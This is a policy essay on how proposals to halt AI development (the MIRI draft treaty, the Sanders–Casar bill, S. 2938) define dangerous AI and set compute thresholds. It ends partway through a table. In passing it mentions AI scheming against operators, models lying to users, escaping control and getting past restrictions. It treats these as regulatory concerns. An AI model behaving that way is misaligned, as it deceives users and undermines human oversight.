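# Value judgments in defining which AI development counts as dangerous

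## What is a halt on AI development, and why is it called neutral?

A halt on AI development is a binding stop on some class of AI work. It can be imposed by a treaty, a national law, or anyone with enough force to make others comply. A pause is a halt that is intended to be temporary. Most people who call for a halt fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which several companies are openly trying to build. They worry that nobody will be able to control such a system, or that whoever controls it will rule everyone else.

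Some supporters also argue that a halt is neutral because it takes no side in humanity's larger disagreements about what a good future contains and who should shape it, and leaves time for those disagreements to continue. If they are right, people of every political and moral outlook have reason to back a halt. But every serious proposal would stop only the dangerous part of AI development, so somebody has to decide which part is dangerous.

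### Training, compute and FLOP

Most proposals for a halt apply to one stage of AI development, training. A modern AI model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that finds good values for them. A computer runs the model on text or tasks, measures how well it did, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers begin with pre-training on very large datasets, then use post-training to turn the raw model into a useful assistant or agent. Running the finished model is called inference. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step such as a multiplication.

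OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), according to an estimate by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in its *Summary* (2026) of its own draft treaty. A single Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so it would need some 320 years at full speed to finish a training run of that size. Developers therefore link thousands of chips together in data centres.

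Regulators can use computing hardware to control AI development because chips in the thousands are expensive, use a lot of power and come from a handful of factories, whereas anyone can copy software. A law or treaty can therefore set a compute threshold, a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a training run is banned or supervised. The threshold is a proxy for what a model can do, which is what worries people. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less compute, keeps making that proxy less reliable.

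### Letters, laws, treaties and force

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the best-known call for a halt, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but no leading lab stopped training such systems in response.

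Unlike a letter, a statute is binding, and legislators in at least two countries have introduced bills. In the U.S. Senate, Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates to protect the public from AI, but would not stop training runs. Sanders has since introduced a second, much broader bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up. Bills from individual members very rarely become law in Britain, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news bulletin from the law firm Pinsent Masons.

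National law stops only one country's developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They propose a treaty and provide a full draft.

People who expect no treaty in time have imagined halting development through a pivotal act, a single decisive action, usually carried out with a powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the deliberately crude example of having an AI "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use for training. Yudkowsky added that he did not advocate doing this and meant it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. One laboratory could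 impose such a halt on the world by force, without asking anybody.

### The argument for neutrality

The case for neutrality begins with doubt about values, and it draws on writers who were often working on other problems. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people may be badly confused about what is ultimately worth having. If so, they should place a high value on keeping the ability to improve their understanding and act on it. Economists call the value of being able to decide later "option value", and extinction would destroy all of it.

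A takeover, in which one group uses advanced AI to rule everyone else and impose its own values, does nearly as much damage. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten individuals would control an obedient superintelligence. Even if those individuals were decent, they would make permanent the moral opinions of one circle of people in one decade, and nobody would be left in a position to correct them. Yudkowsky made a related point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where one of his aims for the builders of a powerful AI was that they should not hijack the destiny of humankind.

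Yudkowsky argued on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, that the builders of the first very powerful AI should have it save the world in the way that needs the least, and least dangerous, thinking by the machine. He called this the "minimality principle". Under it, the builders would ask the AI for one narrow thing that stops the emergency, rather than for the design of a good society. The political equivalent is a minimal halt, which forbids some training runs and aims only to prevent catastrophe and gain time. It leaves every other question open, including how wealth should be distributed and what people owe to animals or to their descendants.

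If all that holds, people with very different values can accept the same halt, each for their own reasons. Scher and colleagues mainly fear misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended. But they point out that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so "others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment".

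Some evidence supports this last step. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio, Donald Trump's former White House adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama. Sanders and Bannon both attended a conference on AI in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But the statement was a single sentence with no threshold, list of exemptions or inspectors, and a coalition this wide would probably split over those details.

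The argument that a halt is neutral deserves suspicion for two reasons. First, Yudkowsky wanted a minimal task for engineering reasons: a small task is easier to specify, and an AI that can do only that task is less likely to kill everyone. His reasoning did not address fairness between people with different values. Second, a task that demands minimal thinking from a machine can still affect people very unequally. Burning every GPU, for example, would harm a hospital that uses them to read its scans.

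The other feature is the word "only" in the claim that a halt only blocks catastrophe. Whoever drafts the halt must already have decided which outcomes are catastrophes and which activities lead to them. Bostrom's own paper, for example, counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. On that view, a halt that never ended would itself be a catastrophe, though someone with modest hopes for technology might see nothing wrong with it.

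### Critch's objection

In a 2022 essay on "pivotal act" intentions, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, criticized the unilateral version of a halt, in which a well-meaning team builds a safe and powerful AI and uses it to shut down every rival project, by force if necessary. Critch argued that the plan does harm well before anyone carries it out. Other laboratories and governments have reason to treat such a team as a threat, which makes them less willing to cooperate and more inclined to race. Team members also trust each other less, since each has to wonder what colleagues who are comfortable with overriding the whole world might do to one another.

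Critch did not deny that the world might need to change course. In a follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed changing it through many acts by many people and institutions rather than a single decisive act. He conceded that this would require more coordination, but thought it might still be more practical and involve less extreme risk-taking.

A defender of pivotal acts can reply that if slow coordination fails and the world ends while its institutions deliberate, no options have been kept open. That reply has force if one is confident both that coordination will fail and that the team's AI will do exactly what the team wants. But it doesn't show that the act is neutral, because even if nearly everybody shared the team's purpose, everyone outside the team would still have had no say.

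### Neutral in aim, in effect, in procedure

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished several senses in which a law can be called neutral, and three of them matter for a halt. A halt is neutral in aim if the reasons for it favour no contested view of the good. It is neutral in effect if its results favour no party. It is neutral in procedure if its makers arrived at the rules in a way that everyone could accept.

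A rule can be neutral in its aim, effect or procedure without being neutral in all three. Suppose a council closes an old bridge to heavy lorries because engineers fear that it will collapse. The limit is neutral in aim because preventing a collapse doesn't favour any particular view of the good life. It isn't neutral in effect, because the haulage firm on the far bank loses an hour on every trip and a competitor that uses vans picks up its customers. Whether the limit is neutral in procedure depends on how the council made and applied it, such as whether the haulage firm got a hearing and whether the council let its own refuse lorries across.

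Rawls thought no constitution could be neutral in its effects, since every set of institutions helps some ways of life flourish while others fade. The same must be true of halts. Anyone who rejects a halt merely because it has winners and losers would also have to reject all law, as well as the open race that exists without a halt, since these have winners and losers too. The useful questions about a halt's effects are therefore how large they are, who gains from them, and whether the drafters could have avoided them.

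Defenders of a halt sometimes overstate how neutral its aim is. Scher and colleagues, answering the objection that their treaty bans research, call the need for the ban "primarily a descriptive statement, not a normative one": to prevent ASI, one must stop the research that leads to it. That may well be true, but it justifies a ban only if preventing ASI is worth giving up the research, which is a value judgement. They argue for this judgement separately, on the ground that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Many people will agree, but the answer depends on how much risk one accepts for how much benefit. A patient whose best hope is a drug that more capable AI might find could weigh these differently without making any factual mistake.

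### Who claims how much

The strongest version of the claim is that a halt takes no side at all. Few writers defend that outright. Toby Ord comes closest, in *The Precipice* (2020), though he writes about existential risk in general and not about halts. Ord defends the protection of humanity's long-term potential on several independent grounds, including duties to people now alive, to future generations and to the past, so that readers with quite different ethics can each find a reason to support it. He leaves the question of what to do with that potential to a later "long reflection". This is a claim to neutrality in aim. Yudkowsky's minimal task can be read similarly, although he argued for it on grounds of safety.

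The weaker claim, that a halt imposes less than the alternatives do, has more defenders. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), accepts that keeping the future open may require locking some institutions in place, and calls this a paradox. Scher and colleagues are blunter about the drawbacks of their treaty, writing that it forgoes beneficial AI, opens some routes to authoritarian abuse, gives up the American lead in AI, risks leaking sensitive information and costs industry money. They think racing toward ASI is worse on balance and, in particular, carries a greater danger of permanent authoritarian rule. This comparison could be correct even if the treaty is not neutral in any of Rawls's senses.

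Sanders and Casar do not claim neutrality. In their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they name "AI oligarchs" as their opponent and present the bill as a way to stop them from building machines that humans cannot control.

### Two texts

General arguments about "a halt" tend to omit the details that determine whom it burdens. Two documents are specific enough to avoid this omission.

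Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the MIRI draft agreement in November 2025. It is a sample treaty with fifteen articles and a commentary on arms control precedents. No state has adopted it, and Scher and his colleagues say the political will to do so does not yet exist. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all other countries. Those two would form its Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of a new Coalition Technical Body. Member states would ban training above a compute threshold, supervise smaller runs, move large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities, and restrict research that advances toward artificial superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. They could use sanctions against outsiders and violators and, as a last resort, cyberattacks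 or military strikes on the facilities concerned. The halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and his colleagues think could take decades. MIRI says the purpose is to gain "breathing room" for better coordination and for research into safe design.

The Sanders–Casar bill, formally the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is a proposed US law. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently ban ASI and place a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has its safety rules in place. After that, companies would submit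 plans before developing an advanced system and need approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would also have to work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence. The bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Sanders will try again in January 2027 with a Senate majority, according to Gioino (2026) in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, but President Trump, who would have to sign any such law, has resisted tighter federal oversight of AI.

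### The choices every halt must make

The two texts differ in reach and in temper, yet their drafters had to answer much the same questions, as would the drafters of any other halt:

- Which harms make development dangerous? Scher and colleagues care most about human extinction. Sanders and Casar also name help with weapons design and AI that deceives people.
- Where does the line lie? Both texts use a compute threshold, and the two figures are a factor of ten apart.
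- Who is exempt? A drafter can write carve-outs, which excuse an activity by name or by an official's decision. Grandfathering lets what existed before the rule carry on, although the same thing would be illegal if new.
- Which research stays legal, and who reads the researchers' work to find out?
- What ends the halt? The date, event or finding that does so is its sunset condition, and somebody must have the authority to declare that it has arrived.
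- How does the halt treat incumbents, the companies and states that already have leading AI systems on the day it begins?

Neither text settles all of these questions, and both would leave much of the judgement about what is dangerous to officials not yet appointed. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research in an emergency. After thirty days, the Executive Council would have to agree to the changes. Under the bill, the secretary of the new department would adjust the compute threshold every year, and the department would determine through its own rule-making when the pause ends.

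## Which harms make AI development dangerous?

Calling an AI project dangerous involves both a forecast and a value judgement. The forecast is that the work could lead to some outcome, with some probability. The judgement is that the outcome would be bad and its probability too high to tolerate given the work's possible benefits. Computer scientists can contribute a lot to the forecast, but their training gives them no special authority over the judgement. Because "dangerous" expresses both, people can easily mistake an expert's use of the word for a purely empirical finding.

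"Dangerous" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams made the term familiar in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where his examples included "brutality" and "courage". Whether an act was brutal depends on what happened, but calling it brutal also criticizes it. Philosophers still argue over whether such words can be split into a neutral description and an attitude. John McDowell doubted that somebody who didn't share the attitude could work out which new cases the word fits. "Dangerous" looks easier to split than "brutal". Drafters of AI laws could state separately which outcomes count, how likely they must be and what benefit would excuse them, but they seldom do.

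### How much risk is too much

*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and two colleagues, is the classic study of how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It mainly argues that people accept options, not risks. A commuter accepts driving to work, along with the risk of a crash, because the bus is slow. If a good train line opened, the same risk might become unacceptable to her. So no level of risk is acceptable in itself, and whoever draws up the list of alternatives has a good deal of influence over the answer. The book examines three ways of deciding, and finds value judgements in all of them: trusting professionals, comparing a new risk with risks that society already tolerates, and using formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis.

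Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable because governments impose strict safeguards, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This argument is hard to rebut on the size of the harm. Its weakness, which all such comparisons share, is that what a society tolerated in the past depended on the benefits and alternatives it had at the time. Other power stations can replace a nuclear plant, but people who hope that ASI would cure most diseases do not think that anything else could do the same.

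The two camps don't always differ in their forecasts. According to Scher and colleagues, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25%. His company builds some of the most capable AI, but he may do this without finding the risk acceptable. If one company stops alone, the others carry on, whereas a legislature can stop every company in its jurisdiction. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even without him.

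The Los Angeles Times carried statements from two AI company employees who support the Sanders–Casar bill, and their reasons show the difference between a forecast and a value judgement. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, forecast that the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". That last claim is a value judgement, because someone could fully share his forecast and still favour developing superintelligence.

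A law could state how much risk it tolerates. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the bill would define. The definitions of ASI in the MIRI draft and the Sanders–Casar bill give no such level, so readers have to infer the tolerance from what each text forbids.

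### The MIRI draft: destruction of humanity

The MIRI draft defines ASI by one outcome. Under Article II, an AI is superintelligent if its cognitive abilities are so far above human ones that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Almost nobody wants that outcome, so this is the best available definition for someone who wants a halt with a neutral aim. Scher and colleagues also list economies destabilized by rapid automation, wars that start because AI undermines nuclear deterrence, large cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and police states with much better surveillance. They think humanity could probably survive all of these, and the draft doesn't use any of them to define what the treaty is meant to prevent.

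People can reasonably reject this ranking of harms, since a survivable catastrophe might still kill hundreds of millions of people. Someone who expects a police state soon and doubts that ASI is possible would write a quite different treaty, probably with less monitoring of researchers.

The word "could" also leaves the forecast incomplete, because Article II doesn't specify how likely the AI's plan must be to succeed, what money or laboratories the AI would have, or how alert its opponents would be. The AI's inclinations don't matter either, so a perfectly obedient system would count if it had the ability. The definition therefore covers an AI that a small group might use for a takeover, although the only harm it names is destruction.

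### The Sanders–Casar bill: superiority, or disempowerment

The American bill defines ASI as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The first criterion doesn't mention harm, so it would ban an AI that outperformed people at most tasks even if it never hurt anyone. One defense of this criterion is the forecast that any such system is bound to be dangerous. Another is the view that humans should remain the most capable minds on Earth even if a more capable machine were safe. Only people who hold the second view would want the ban to last after the safety problem had been solved.

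The sponsors have changed their description of this half. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from before the bill's introduction, covered AI that can "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of domains, or that developers could easily modify to do so. In the press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, the AI must exceed humans across "most domains". The difference matters now because of Astra, a model that OpenAI released on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly on a level with humans. If Brockman was right, the earlier wording would probably have covered a product already on sale, and the later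 wording might not.

The half about disempowerment includes the example, in the press release, that an AI might disempower humanity "including by overthrowing the federal government". The earlier summary had "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". American legislators naturally want to protect the American state, and a system that could topple it could probably topple most others. But the phrase treats the fall of one government as humanity losing power, which a reader in Beijing or Tehran is unlikely to accept as neutral. It would also be awkward in negotiations, since the bill tells American officials to seek international agreements against superintelligence. "Undermining" was worse, and the sponsors did well to leave it out of the later release, because a system could undermine a government by finding and publishing embarrassing documents.

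Sanders gave reporters a much longer list of harms. He said AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and that it could endanger democratic institutions and the financial system, according to Roll Call.

### S. 2938: a long list of harms, and only a test

The third text, the U.S. Senate bill titled the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would require testing but would not halt development. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would pay at least $1 million a day if they refused.

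Its definition of ASI has three conditions, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does. The system must be able to work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals in open-ended settings, and it must match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks. It must also have at least the potential to alter its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". Outperforming humans is therefore not enough to make a system ASI, although it would be under the Sanders–Casar bill. Because the last condition includes "risks", an official would have to judge a system dangerous before classifying it as ASI.

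The tests cover a much broader category, the "adverse AI incident". It includes loss of control, scheming (an AI deceiving the people who run it), threats to critical infrastructure and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". It also includes the risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government turns an AI into a weapon, but not the risk that the US government does so. Loss of control includes cases where an AI merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, so many ordinary software bugs would qualify.

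Hawley and Blumenthal could include this many harms because a listed harm leads to an examination. If legislators attached prison terms to the same list, they would have to decide how much erosion of a healthy labour market counts as a crime.

| Harm | MIRI draft agreement | Sanders–Casar bill | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | The whole definition of ASI | One way to meet the definition | Something the tests must assess |
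| Loss of human control | A route to extinction | Counts separately, as disempowerment | Counts, even in mild forms |
| Help with weapons | A survivable harm | A banned trait | Counts if an adversary of the US benefits |
| Job loss | A survivable harm | No part of the definition of ASI | Counts |
| Concentrated power | A survivable harm | A theme of the sponsors' speeches, but no part of the definition of ASI | Counts as lost competition and civil liberties |
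| Overthrow of a government | Not singled out | The US government is the sponsors' example | Not singled out |

Unlike the three, President Trump treats falling behind a rival country as the main danger. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Roll Call. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* adds that he promised to encourage superintelligence and ordered his administration to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. If that practice lasts, federal documents will use nearly the same term for AI in general and for the technology Sanders and Casar want to ban.

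### Defining a ban by outcome or by capability

Even if everyone agreed that extinction was the harm to prevent, defining a ban by that outcome would create a legal problem. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a ban on "whatever could lead to human extinction" gives a court nothing to measure until the extinction has happened, when no court would be left to enforce the ban. Nuclear agreements avoid this problem by regulating quantities and activities that come earlier, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The post calls for equally exact limits on AI capabilities, and offers copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving people systematically only as illustrations. Without such limits, company lawyers would look for gaps, as they do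 in tax law, and "80% avoided" is not good enough for a ban on something that could kill everyone.

The criticism applies to campaign slogans more than to the MIRI draft. Article II refers to what an AI could do, so a violation can occur before any disaster. But no inspector can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, so under Scher and colleagues' draft, anyone who trains an AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating" ASI. "Dangerous AI activities" are those that substantially raise the risk of ASI, including early steps, and the Coalition Technical Body can extend the list. Scher and colleagues considered as a precedent the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, but they thought a rule about design would be too weak for ASI because somebody could build it by accident.

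In practice, a developer would break the treaty by exceeding a limit on computation, and the definition of ASI would explain why the limit exists. Drafters still have to decide how to translate a fear of extinction into a specific limit.

### Precursor traits

Sanders and Casar's bill is closer to the lawyer's advice. It bans ASI itself and any system with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get past restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

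Some of these traits are signs that ASI may be coming. If AI can do AI research, for example, each generation can help build the next (recursive self-improvement), and progress might become very fast. But helping to design a nerve agent is bad in itself and isn't much of a step towards superintelligence. Calling it a precursor means that the bill covers people's misuse of AI under a heading that seems to be about machines. Casar said more directly in the press release that the bill would immediately halt "other dangerous AI capabilities" and gave biochemical weapons as an example.

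In November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that the list would outlaw AI that people already use. He cited the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one listed trait, so by the sponsors' own description the leading companies' current models would be illegal. Schlangen also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research and development. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill's use of "automate" has no such qualifier. Casar has said that the bill targets recursive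 self-improvement, but the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Sanders and Casar don't need to dispute these facts. They cited what current models can do as the reason for the bill, and on their view a ban that excluded those models would fail to address the danger. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, and that letting companies set safety commitments by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so perhaps a company could keep a model in service by training such a capability out of it. That may be hard to do for deceiving humans, which is on the list, because Scher and colleagues note that models still lie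 to their users despite their developers' best efforts.

I think the weaker part of the argument is Schlangen's complaint that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

Laws commonly apply before anyone gets hurt. American export-control law, the lawyer's example, makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. The stronger complaint is that people who face prison need to be able to tell what is forbidden, and "greatly accelerate" sets no numerical threshold. Casar now also wants what he calls a "skinny bill" in the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement. That bill would be easier to defend as a measure against superintelligence alone, though its drafters would still have to choose how much automation of research is too much.

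### The cost of delay

None of the definitions counts going without better AI as a harm, but opponents of a halt do. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the bill a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The MIRI draft, though, would leave existing models in use and allow narrow systems in fields such as medicine. How much a halt would harm patients therefore depends on how many cures require more capable general AI than we have now, which nobody knows.

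The deeper dispute is about whose losses count. If future generations matter as much as people alive now, even a small reduction in existential risk could justify a very long delay, because so many people could live in the future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues from a utilitarian standpoint that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

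Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead adopts a person-affecting stance, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, and he counts only people who already exist. He writes that, from this perspective, developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ageing and disease, which will kill everyone now alive unless medicine advances enormously.

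Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence with never launching it. Suppose a person has *L* years left without it and *M* years if it goes well, and dies at once if it goes badly. Launching gives more expected years of life whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 1 − *L*/*M*. Under his assumptions this limit is about 97%, which implies that success would make the rest of a life about 33 times longer. The limit depends on that multiplier, and would be 50% if superintelligence only doubled the years people had left.

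Critics objected that a gamble like this resembles killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% can live for a very long time. Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models account for progress in safety, differences in quality of life, and the possibility that each extra year is worth less than the one before. In these models, high probabilities of catastrophe are still often worth accepting. Under many settings, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, although he warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

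About a quarter of the people now alive will die within thirty years, the length of halt that MIRI has in mind. If success would give the survivors enormously long lives, and the halt removed all the risk, then by a rough calculation the halt would be better for people now alive only if the risk of launching today were above about 25%. At the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, it would be worse for them. A two-year halt would need to remove only one or two percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. Someone who cares only about people now alive can therefore still favour a halt, even a long one, if they share Yudkowsky's forecast that ASI built with present methods would kill everyone.

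Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, called the accelerationism he found in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Existing people also care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as whether their children have good lives and whether the world goes on after them.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting stance is correct. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online, he wrote that he had left out the perspective of minimizing existential risk to save space, and that a full answer would have to include it. But he has pointed out that voters and governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. If so, a legislature that halted AI for decades on behalf of future generations would be applying a standard it uses almost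 nowhere else. Those harmed by the halt would mainly be people who are old or ill today.

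## What does a compute threshold decide?

The MIRI draft and the Sanders–Casar bill respond to different fears, but officials would enforce both largely by counting floating-point operations. The count is factual, but choosing the limit requires a value judgment because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous AI. Drafters who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about whether it would be worse to ban something harmless or to allow something deadly.

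### Why drafters count arithmetic

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the trained system can do. They settled for compute because no one can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. In a post explaining its thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that testing the finished model could be too late, since a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it exists. A developer does know roughly how many chips a run will use and for how long, so it can declare the total compute in advance, and an inspector can check that total against the chips in the building.

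A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument than a descriptive one. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a kiloton measures the force of an explosion, while a FLOP measures only the computation used in training. Two developers could each use 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and one might get a capable assistant while the other's training run failed.

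Researchers might in principle calculate how much compute is dangerous, but MIRI's post explains why scaling laws don't help much with this. These laws, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020, relate the compute used in pre-training to how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Nobody has a reliable way to translate better text prediction into real abilities, such as doing AI research without help. The laws also assume that methods and data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly.

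Training compute can also understate a model's abilities, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways this happens. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, so the small model gets similar abilities for much less compute. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to some purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which adds no training compute.

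### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the drafter's problem inductive risk, the risk of acting on a wrong conclusion. Richard Rudner made the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He reasoned that because no amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad each possible error would be. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of poison should demand more certainty than someone testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

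Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and needed enough evidence to accept that too.

Heather Douglas took the argument further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that these choices arise throughout a study, not only at its end. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and reported different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, and leaving it out makes them more likely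 to permit a harmful one. Scientists also had to choose whether to assume that dioxin is harmless below some dose.

Under Jeffrey's division of labour, AI researchers would estimate how risk varies with compute, and a legislature or a conference of states would decide how much compute to allow. This is attractive for a halt because it would at least make clear who was responsible for the value judgement. But values also affect the researchers' estimates, as Douglas's work would lead one to expect. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A company that required proof of such help before reporting a danger could run the same tests and report none.

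### One forecast, two lines

An invented example shows how much the value judgement can matter. Suppose everyone agrees that each time a regulator raises the threshold for a ban from 10<sup>k−1</sup> to 10<sup>k</sup> FLOP, the probability of catastrophe rises by 10<sup>k−28</sup>. Raising the threshold from 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>, for example, adds 0.01 percentage points, and raising it from there to 10<sup>25</sup> adds another 0.1. Suppose also that each tenfold increase brings one unit of benefit, through better medicines, cheaper software and so on.

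Let *R* be the harm of a catastrophe divided by the benefit of one step. A step is worth taking as long as *R* × 10<sup>k−28</sup> is less than one, so the threshold belongs at *k* = 28 − log<sub>10</sub> *R*.

| Line moves up to | Added probability of catastrophe | Expected loss if *R* = 100 | Expected loss if *R* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 |
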